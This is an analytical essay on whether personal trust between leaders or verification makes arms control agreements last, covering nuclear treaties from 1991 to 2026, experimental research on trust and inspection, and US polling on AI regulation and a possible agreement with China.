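On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered thousands of weapons but involved no treaty or inspections.

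START I took nine years to negotiate. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went faster mainly because both governments already wanted to be rid of many of the weapons they covered. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. The American army had kept many of its short-range weapons for a war in a divided Germany, but Germany had since reunified. Good relations with Gorbachev probably made it easier for Bush to announce the American cuts, but he would have lost little if Moscow had done nothing in return.

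Both countries made large cuts that outlasted Bush and Gorbachev. But American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, and they had no agreed way to check. The weapons still cause disputes. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, calling Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Inspections in the 1990s could at least have given the two governments an agreed count of the weapons.

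George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin also agreed to limits without verification, though they did so in a treaty. They had got on well when they first met, in Slovenia in 2001, and Bush said afterwards that he had got a sense of Putin's soul. Their Moscow Treaty of May 2002 required each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. It contained no counting rules, no procedures for destroying weapons and no inspections.

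In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, a doctoral thesis that Wheeler helped to supervise, Alecsandru (2020) argues that Bush agreed to a formal treaty because he had come to trust Putin to a limited degree, although Putin did not return the trust. Bush disliked formal arms control and had just withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and both his vice president and his defence secretary opposed a new treaty. Some accounts credit pressure from the Senate, but Alecsandru points out that two leading senators sent their demand for a treaty in mid-March, after Bush had told his advisers on 12 February that he was willing to give Putin one.

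Bush's own words suggest that he was not risking much. He told his advisers that he wanted something "that lasts beyond our presidencies", but also said he was willing to throw Putin "some bones". He wanted to be able to leave the treaty, and he had already decided to make the cuts. Trust may explain why Putin got a signed document, but not why the two countries reduced their arsenals.

The presidents could also leave verification out of the Moscow Treaty because START I inspections were still under way. When START I expired in December 2009, Bush had left office, Putin was prime minister, and relations had soured over Russia's war in Georgia. The Moscow Treaty then remained in force without inspections for fourteen months, until New START replaced it.

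### START I and New START

The Soviet Union dissolved five months after Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four countries agreed to take on the Soviet obligations, and all except Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons. Both Bush and Gorbachev had left office by the time the treaty took effect on 5 December 1994.

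The successors inherited a detailed set of procedures. START I provided for twelve kinds of inspection and the exchange of data from missile tests. American crews cut retired B-52 bombers into pieces and left them in the open for three months so Russian satellites could see them. In 1994 the United States complained that Russia had turned SS-19 missiles into space rockets without giving the required notice, and the two sides settled the matter the following year.

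START I survived partly for reasons other than inspection. The United States helped pay to dismantle the Soviet arsenal, much of which Russia could not afford to maintain. Ukraine held out for security assurances, and on the day START I took effect, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in Budapest to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, but continued to receive American nuclear inspectors under New START. Monitoring hardly explains the difference, since the seizure of Crimea was obvious without inspectors. Russia still wanted to know what was in the American arsenal, but no longer had enough reason to respect Ukraine's borders.

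New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Their negotiators had been unable to agree on whether every missile should carry a serial number, how many inspections to allow, and how much telemetry, or data from missile tests, to share. According to Alecsandru, the two presidents settled much of this in December 2009 while in Copenhagen for climate talks. Medvedev accepted serial numbers as long as both sides used them the same way. Moscow had proposed ten inspections a year, and Obama got eighteen by accepting telemetry on only five missiles a year.

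Alecsandru attributes these compromises to mutual trust, which she traces to earlier private exchanges about missile defence and Iran. But they look at least as much like ordinary bargaining. Two months later Medvedev again sought limits on missile defence in the treaty, and dropped the demand only after Obama said he would rather have no treaty.

The Russians also used friendship as an argument against inspection. Under START I, American monitors had been stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory, and the Obama administration wanted to keep them there. An American official recalled the Russians asking why inspectors were necessary, since "We're all friends now". New START did not allow the monitors to stay. Brad Roberts, a Pentagon official at the time, told Alecsandru that the presidents' trust was enough to conclude the treaty but "didn't permeate other layers of decision-making".

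New START's inspections continued after both presidents who signed the treaty had left office. Putin replaced Medvedev in 2012, and Trump replaced Obama in 2017. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each country carried out eighteen inspections in 2011, the maximum allowed, and that the two had soon exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces. The treaty nearly ended in February 2021, when its first ten years ran out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had rejected Trump's terms for a short extension, and Joe Biden agreed to a full five years shortly after taking office.

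By then the inspections had stopped. Both governments had suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and after invading Ukraine in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States declared this a violation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. Russia then announced that it was suspending the treaty and, according to the State Department (2025), stopped providing all the required data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its own in return. It still notified Moscow of missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it to, according to the State Department (2023). Shultz and Shevardnadze had signed that agreement at the Reagan–Gorbachev summit in Moscow.

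American experts disagreed about what was left of New START. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that some called it a "zombie" treaty. One critic told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding that inspections resume. But Russia kept observing the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. So the limits held for almost six years after the last inspection.

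This is evidence that the treaty did not depend on inspectors alone. Satellites could still detect missile silos and submarines, and Russia was paying for a war. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the United States became less sure of Russia's warhead total the longer it went without inspections.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year. Liang reports that Trump called this a good idea, but that Washington never formally replied. Trump later said of the treaty, "if it expires, it expires" (quoted in Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. That resembles the informal pledges of 1991, except that neither government is now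 eager to get rid of the weapons concerned. DiNanno has suggested that the United States could increase its arsenal.

Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps to limit arsenals. The three leaders also repeated the line from Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, had last endorsed it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

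Trump called Putin "my friend" in Shenzhen, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Putin said the summit's declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A more promising sign was that Xi did not repeat, before the meeting, China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But China has a little over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, so equal limits would have little appeal to China.

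### A verified deal that one side left

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Obama and Kerry argued that the deal relied on proof and did not require trust. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, used cameras and electronic seals to monitor Iran's enrichment plants. They could also demand access to undeclared sites, with a procedure to settle objections within 24 days. The United States had given up a similar right in the INF talks once it realised that Soviet inspectors would have it too, but under the 2015 deal only Iran had to open its sites.

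Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles, and that Iran had lied about its past work on weapons. Better inspection would not have resolved any of these complaints. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them gradually. The inspectors reported the breaches, but Iran reduced their access in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

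Supporters of verification can reply that the Iran nuclear deal was weak in other ways. Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave by announcement, which probably made leaving easier. But Trump also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved by a large majority.

The deal had some personal trust behind it, though not between heads of state. Kerry had negotiated for so long with his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, that when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, they arranged the sailors' release by telephone within a day. Such a relationship helps only while both people hold office. Kerry left a year later, and the next administration had no comparable contact with Tehran.

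On this evidence, verification can protect a government from being cheated, but it cannot make a new leader want the agreement. The Iranians had more reason to doubt that Obama could bind his successors than to doubt his intentions.

### The debate over *Trusting Enemies*

Five weeks after leaving the Iran deal, Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore. Wheeler had asked beforehand how Kim could rely on a president who was thinking of scrapping that deal, and whether Kim's successors would honour any promise he made. The summit produced a short statement and a good deal of praise. Trump called military exercises with South Korea "very provocative" and suspended them without consulting South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. Kim held off on further nuclear and long-range missile tests. But their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement, and in May Kim tested short-range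 missiles. Trump said he did not consider this a breach of trust.

Stein, in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, takes the Trump-Kim case as evidence that a trusting relationship could not overcome the dispute over what each side would give up. Wheeler answered in 2019 that it was too soon to say, and that the cancelled exercises and the pause in testing were signs of limited de-escalation. He was right about the pause, as Kim did not test another long-range missile until 2022. But seven years after the Hanoi summit, Stein's reading looks stronger, because neither leader had accepted an obligation or any means of verification that their successors could build on.

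Stein contrasts the Korean summits with Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977. Wheeler had mentioned the visit only to show that a dramatic gesture may fail, because Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not take it as proof of peaceful intent. Stein replies that most of Israel's senior leaders did read Sadat correctly and could then, for the first time, consider giving back Sinai. They could both be right, but if so, the example is awkward for Wheeler, because the two countries made peace even though Begin was unconvinced.

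At Camp David in September 1978, President Carter kept Begin and Sadat apart for most of the thirteen days and carried proposals between them. The 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel limited forces in Sinai, and foreign observers checked compliance. Islamist officers assassinated Sadat in October 1981, but Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai the following April, and Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the peace for the next three decades. American aid gave both governments another reason to keep it. Carter's mediation did much of what a personal bond does in Wheeler's theory, and the observers and the aid continued after all three leaders were no longer in office.

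Stein also argues, more broadly, that Wheeler's theory requires too much, because the whole process fails if any step toward a bond fails. She concludes that the theory may be elegant but have little relevance to most of world politics. Jervis, who introduced the debate, finds it discouraging but unsurprising that only one of Wheeler's three pairs of leaders completed the process. He also defends Wheeler's choice of subject, because every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations, while most academic theories leave them out.

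Wheeler made a partial concession by counting relationships like that of the elder Bush and Gorbachev, in which leaders have some trust but still calculate risk. This extends the theory to many more cases but makes it harder to test, since almost any working relationship would now count as partial support. He also answered Yarhi-Milo's charge of circular reasoning by separating two kinds of evidence. In his account, leaders first judge each other from tone and manner when they meet, and the resulting bond then helps them interpret what the other's government does. This removes the circularity, but the argument depends on leaders being good judges of tone and manner.

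Wheeler had a weaker answer to the objection, raised by Stein, Yarhi-Milo and Jervis, that trust between two people does not automatically pass to their governments. India and Pakistan show how serious this problem can be. In February 1999 Atal Bihari Vajpayee travelled by bus to Lahore, where he and Nawaz Sharif signed a declaration promising to reduce the risk of nuclear war. By May the two armies were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing the two sides. In October General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, overthrew Sharif.

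In Wheeler's account, Vajpayee was right about Sharif, but neither man could control the Pakistani army. Musharraf later claimed that Sharif had known of the plan, which Sharif denied. If Musharraf was telling the truth, Vajpayee also misjudged Sharif, though the result for India was the same either way.

Another agreement between the two countries has lasted longer. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto agreed that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations, and that each would give the other a list of them every January. Both leaders had lost office before the first exchange, in 1992, and the exchanges continued through the Kargil war and the coup. The agreement gives limited protection because nobody inspects the sites and the lists may be incomplete, but officials can carry it out even when the leaders don't trust each other.

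Wheeler called the passage of trust from individuals to whole societies the "holy grail" of international relations theory, and agreed that his book had not explained it. The Lahore process suggests that trust between leaders may even be dangerous when a leader does not control his own country's armed forces, because it can make the other side less vigilant.

### Trust below the top

In the SALT II talks, some trust developed between the negotiators while their leaders remained suspicious of each other. Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a treaty with Gerald Ford at Vladivostok in 1974, which somewhat weakened his political position at home. In March 1977 Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, sent his secretary of state to Moscow to propose much deeper cuts. According to Alecsandru, Brezhnev took this, together with Carter's criticism of the Soviet human rights record, as a personal affront.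 Carter wanted to meet him to show his sincerity, but the Soviets refused a summit until the treaty was ready, partly because Brezhnev was ill. The two men did not meet until June 1979, when they signed it.

The delegations in Geneva worked almost without a break. After each formal session, the two chief negotiators met with only their interpreters present. Ralph Earle, who led the American team from 1978, remembered that his first counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, mostly read out prepared answers. Semenov's successor, Viktor Karpov, was Earle's age, spoke excellent English and could talk more freely. A Soviet general who took part said years later that the two sides had never trusted each other completely, but "the level of trust rose".

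Trust rose unevenly. Thomas Graham, the American legal adviser, recalled a trade in which Karpov made his concession and the Americans then failed to make theirs. Graham wanted to warn Karpov, but colleagues strongly advised him not to, and Karpov's deputy accused Graham of deception. Karpov still went on negotiating. Alecsandru takes this as a sign that he was willing to trust, but Karpov may simply have had instructions from Moscow to finish the treaty.

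The negotiators' hardest problem with verification was telemetry, which the Soviets had begun to encode. They eventually agreed to ban encoding wherever it would "impede" verification. The Americans left the word undefined because a precise definition would have revealed what their listening posts could pick up, but this made the rule vague enough to argue about later.

Alecsandru argues that SALT II required trust between the chief negotiators. She notes that Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons, and concludes that something other than technical knowledge must have guided them. But that could have been their instructions from Moscow. Most of her evidence comes from participants' recollections at a 1994 conference. SALT II also relied on satellites and intercepted signals for verification, so neither side had to let foreigners into a missile factory. The Geneva meetings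 probably made agreement quicker and more precise, but it is much less clear that the treaty would have failed without them.

SALT II's limits outlasted the leaders who signed it. The Senate never approved the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Carter left office in 1981 and Brezhnev died in 1982. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The treaty had no inspectors or legal force, and the leaders who signed it did not trust each other, but for several years both militaries preferred known limits to having none.

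Argentina and Brazil went further, turning contact between their presidents into a permanent institution. Under military rule, both countries had built uranium enrichment plants, partly in secret and outside international inspection. In July 1987 Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's elected president, invited President José Sarney of Brazil to the Argentine plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian plant the following April. Scientists and officials joined the visits, and a joint committee met regularly between visits.

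Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil had both left office by the time formal inspections began. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed in July 1991 to found a joint agency, ABACC, in which Argentines inspect Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Collor resigned the next year while facing impeachment, but the inspections have continued under governments of left and right in both countries.

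This sequence fits Wheeler's view that trust makes inspection possible, and it offers one answer to his critics, because the visits involved the people who would have to make inspection work. But the two countries had an easier task than the superpowers. Neither had a nuclear weapon, and their military governments had already settled a quarrel over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Both also wanted foreign technology, which was easier to get with inspectors in place. Even so, in 2004 Brazil put panels around its new centrifuges at Resende to hide their design from IAEA inspectors, who agreed to track the uranium going in and out without a full view of the machines.

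## Statistics and experiments: turnover, meetings, monitoring and public support

Ten well-known cases cannot show how often agreements outlive the leaders who made them or how much a meeting between leaders usually achieves. Political scientists have tried to answer both questions by counting alliances, treaties and official visits. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on what happens when people talk before dealing with each other or check on each other afterwards.

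### Commitments after a change of leader

New leaders sometimes drop their predecessors' commitments because they depend on different supporters. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this on alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 1989. They looked at new leaders whose support came from different domestic interests than their predecessors' did, as when a left-wing party replaces a right-wing one. In non-democratic states, such leaders were more likely to break off an alliance early, but in democracies the change made no statistically significant difference.

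Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended the argument beyond alliances in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. Leaders of democracies have to appeal to a broad electorate and get their policies past other institutions, so a new leader often changes foreign policy less than the campaign suggested. IGCC, a University of California research institute, interviewed Leeds and Mattes and summarized their book as suggesting that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people generally assume (IGCC, 2023).

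Officials in Beijing might reasonably doubt this after Trump left both the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal. Those agreements were with rivals, whereas allies usually share an enemy, which gives them more reason to stay together. The alliance data also end in 1989, and the lack of an effect among democracies could mean there were too few cases to detect one. The result for non-democracies is less worrying for an agreement with China than it looks. A successor picked by the Communist Party would probably rely on many of the same groups as Xi does. The succession alone should therefore not endanger an agreement, though a factional struggle might.

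A change of leader could also help, as McGillivray and Smith's theory predicts, by ending a quarrel that the old leader started. *A certain gamble* (2023) disputes the statistical evidence for this. Earlier studies found that rivalries tend to end after a change of leader, but they often failed to separate a new leader from a new system of government, and the article argues that only a new system should end a rivalry. If so, Gorbachev's reforms of the Soviet state would deserve more credit for ending the Cold War than his friendship with Reagan. But the INF Treaty came before the most important of those reforms, so even if the argument is right, it doesn't rule out agreements while the old system is still in place.

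### Whether treaties change behaviour

An agreement can last for decades without changing how its members behave. Costa Rica has kept its promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, but it never planned to build any. A simple comparison of members with non-members therefore makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to take on treaty commitments and adjusting for that willingness when they compared countries inside and outside the NPT. Countries that ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

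Other researchers have reached different results. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reviews thirteen quantitative studies that disagree and considers whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect at all. This is difficult partly because few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. A government may also join the treaty at the same time as it gives up the idea of building them, for private reasons that no dataset records.

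Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq tried while it was a member, and inspectors did not discover how far it had got until after the 1991 Gulf War. Since the treaty combines a promise with inspections, we cannot tell from its record how much either would have achieved alone. But nearly every government has joined, and most of their leaders barely know each other, so personal trust between them cannot have contributed much.

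### Counting summits

Researchers have done much less statistical work on meetings between leaders. Druckman and Wallensteen (2021), in *Summit Meetings*, compiled a dataset of American summits with Soviet and Russian leaders and called systematic research on summits "remarkably scant". Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025), in *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign trips, partly because little was known about how visits affect conflict between states. The dataset covers 78,641 trips. The Korbel School (2025) at the University of Denver reports in a summary that travel and conflict influence each other.

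Simple counts of summits are therefore hard to interpret. Summits will look more useful than they are if leaders meet because relations are already improving, and less useful if they meet because a crisis has broken out.

*Cold War Tango*, a study of when American and Soviet leaders wanted summits, found that the leaders' time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. Insecure leaders may want meetings to help them stay in office. Malis and Smith (2020) studied American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 and found that meeting the US president greatly reduced a foreign leader's risk of losing office. They argue that the visit signals the leader's strength. fp21's *Does UNGA Matter*, a review of research on face-to-face diplomacy, describes the result more cautiously as a correlation. Presidents may instead be avoiding leaders who look likely to lose office.

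So leaders can benefit from a summit without learning anything about each other. This may help explain why friendly summits between rivals are more common than agreements between them. But it doesn't show that summits are useless, and nobody can run an experiment in which some pairs of leaders meet and others don't.

### What people learn by talking

Laboratory experiments allow that kind of comparison, though with less important participants. In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from experiments in which some participants could talk to each other and others could not. Talking increased cooperation by about one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of research. It means that a typical participant who could talk was more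 cooperative than about five out of six of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations when people talked face to face and only 0.46 when they wrote to each other. Balliet found no significant difference between talking before a series of decisions and talking during it.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) examines why talking helps people cooperate. People might feel closer to each other, make promises they don't want to break, or work out who is likely to cooperate and treat that person accordingly. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, whereas on a strict reading of Kydd's theory, conversation without concessions should change little. The paper attributes roughly 74 per cent of the increase, or about 41 points, to people recognising how cooperative their partners were, which is close to what Holmes thinks leaders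 do at summits.

People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which a total of 24,483 participants tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies.

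Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a counterpart is sincere, then meets the counterpart and believes what they say. If the leader judges honesty as well as the average participant, the estimate should rise only to about 43 per cent. The same starting estimate rose to 73 per cent in the earlier example of a troop withdrawal, which a trustworthy rival was four times as likely to make as an untrustworthy one. A single impression of honesty is therefore very weak evidence compared with an act that an untrustworthy rival is much less likely to take.

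Two further results from Bond and DePaulo are worrying for summits. People tended to regard those they were talking with as honest, which suggests that meeting a rival could make a leader too trusting. People who badly wanted to be believed also looked deceptive, so a sincere leader with a lot to lose might seem dishonest.

The two bodies of research could both be right if it is easier to recognise a generally cooperative person than a particular lie. Participants in a dilemma experiment also have little reason to prepare a deception, and many of them are cooperative and look it. Political leaders have spent their careers learning to seem sincere, and they arrive at talks with instructions and advisers. The lie-detection studies are therefore probably the better guide when a leader has a strong reason to deceive.

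Trust seems to matter for cooperation, whatever its source. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 212 results, found a positive relation between trust and cooperation that was stronger where people's interests conflicted more. This gives Wheeler and his co-authors some support, since rival states have sharply conflicting interests. But much of this evidence is correlational, and people who trust others may simply be more cooperative in general.

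The most relevant research on real summits uses case studies rather than experiments. Holmes and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *The Psychological Logic of Peace Summits*, compare the successful Camp David negotiations of 1978 with the failed ones of 2000, when Bill Clinton brought together Ehud Barak of Israel and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. They argue that leaders need empathy to overcome a deep conflict, which means understanding what the other side thinks and feels and showing that understanding. This kind of empathy does not require trust or liking, so it may be a more realistic aim than friendship for leaders who dislike each other.

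With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of empathy from everything else that differed. Begin and Sadat were mainly bargaining over Sinai, while Barak and Arafat had to deal with Jerusalem and Palestinian refugees. Carter also kept Begin and Sadat apart for most of the summit, so much of the understanding between them must have passed through him. Historians may also see more empathy in negotiations they already know succeeded.

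### Whether checking damages trust

If inspection offends the people it checks, a government that asks for more of it could get less cooperation. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this idea with students in Zurich. One player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose any amount.

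Agents gave about 25 points on average when the principal left them free, but about 12 when the principal required at least 5. When the minimum was 10, free agents gave about 23 and constrained agents about 18. Selfish agents would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so imposing a minimum should always benefit the principal. Many agents, however, took the minimum as a sign of distrust. They gave more when the experimenters imposed it instead of the principal.

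Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, and their results mostly conflicted with the original. They still found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits.

*The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments in which some pairs could use binding contracts and others could use non-binding ones. People who cooperated under a binding contract tended to attribute their cooperation to the contract, and trust fell when it was no longer available. People with non-binding contracts were more likely to credit each other, which gave them a better basis for trust.

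This conclusion can be sensible. Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy rival would comply 95 per cent of the time. Without inspection, an untrustworthy rival might comply 40 per cent of the time, so a year of compliance should raise the estimate to about 61 per cent, if the government could observe it. If good inspection makes the untrustworthy rival comply 90 per cent of the time, the same year raises the estimate only to about 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an inspection regime can work very well while governments learn almost nothing about each other's intentions.

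That matters most when the inspections stop. Governments that have relied on them for ten years may trust each other no more than when they started, which is a reason to make inspections under an AI agreement permanent rather than fixed-term. It is a weaker reason to avoid inspections altogether, because a government wants its rival to comply and does not need to know whether the rival would have complied without them.

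Inspection is also less insulting for states than control was for the Zurich students, where a principal chose to control an agent who had no say and could not control the principal in return. Arms control inspections usually go both ways under rules that both governments have accepted, which is closer to the version of the experiment in which the experimenters set the minimum. The inspectors at Votkinsk seem to have left with more respect for their hosts. Inspections under the 2015 Iran deal went only one way, so the Zurich results may apply better there.

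### From students to states

None of these experiments involved anything like the stakes of an arms agreement. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) came somewhat closer by studying a British television game show, *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked and then secretly chose whether to split a pot of money or try to steal all of it. The pots averaged more than $20,000, and about half the contestants chose to split. But contestants did not seem more likely to split with opponents who might be expected to do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were judging each other's intentions and acting on them.

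Participants' inexperience may be less of a problem than it appears, and results from undergraduates may also apply to political leaders. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) collected 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tested on both political elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

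The larger difference is that a president does not act alone. Participants in an experiment know the rules and payoffs, and can cooperate simply by deciding to. A leader who decides to cooperate needs the support of the army, the intelligence agencies and possibly a legislature. Leaders also have experts who can check their impressions against other evidence, so an organisation may correct a misjudgment as well as obstruct a good decision. Experiments can reasonably support claims about how two people form expectations of each other, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those expectations will lead to a treaty.

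### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

Leaders also matter when they have to win support at home. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, and when he visited Beijing in 1972, most Americans did not suspect him of weakness. Political scientists have asked whether hawks, who are known for a hard line, are better placed to make peace than doves, who are known for preferring conciliation.

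Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran survey experiments in which Americans read about fictional presidents. The experiments varied whether the president had been a hawk or a dove and whether he reached out to an enemy. Hawks had an advantage with the public when they sought better relations, whether or not the effort succeeded.

Mattes and Weeks found evidence for two explanations of why hawks have an advantage in making peace. Voters had more confidence in a peace policy when it came from a hawk, presumably because a hawk would not make concessions without good cause. They also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate, whereas a dove who did so only confirmed a reputation for softness.

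A treaty with public support still needs Senate approval. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dovish president can also get arms control approved, but usually has to concede more than a hawk, who starts with more credibility. The public looks to hawkish senators for reassurance about a dove's treaty, so those senators can demand something in return for their support. Obama, for example, promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex while he was trying to win Republican votes for New START.

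A rival can trust a hawk's ability to deliver an agreement without trusting the hawk's intentions. A Chinese official who thinks an American president is hostile may still believe that the president can get an agreement approved and protect it from critics. Reagan, for example, had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in a 1983 speech, which made it harder for senators to call him soft on Moscow when he asked them to approve the INF Treaty.

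A hawk's advantage has limits. Hawks are presumably less likely to want an agreement, and a reputation that reassures American voters may frighten the other government. The experiments also used fictional presidents, and Americans already have firm opinions about the real one. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, so an agreement from him would be the kind of surprise that helps a hawk. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of American adults disapprove of his handling of AI. He would probably have an easier time with Republican senators, who might attack the same agreement from a Democrat.

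### Public support for AI agreements

Most Americans want AI kept under control, and the polls differ mainly in how much they mention China. About eight in ten say the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders add that slightly under half consider competing with China highly important. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them.

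Support depends partly on the choices a question offers. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress to keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority preferred stricter rules, even at some risk to America's lead. But a September 2026 Politico poll found Americans split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that 63 per cent of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

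All of these questions concern unilateral American restraint. An agreement that also restrained China would remove much of the reason to fear restraint, so support for it could well be higher. But Americans would also have to believe that China was complying, and many are already suspicious of China. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 54 per cent called China unfriendly or an enemy. Yet 35 per cent wanted a closer relationship with China and only 15 per cent a more distant one, with Republicans and Democrats answering almost identically.

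*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent gave a score of six or more out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of oversight, multinational and public-private partnerships together were more popular than the US government or private firms.

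In the survey, each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 per cent. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 per cent, but had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership. People who worry about China therefore seem more inclined to favour national control, but not less inclined to favour international bodies. The survey did not say whether China would belong to the partnership, and specifying this could easily change the answers.

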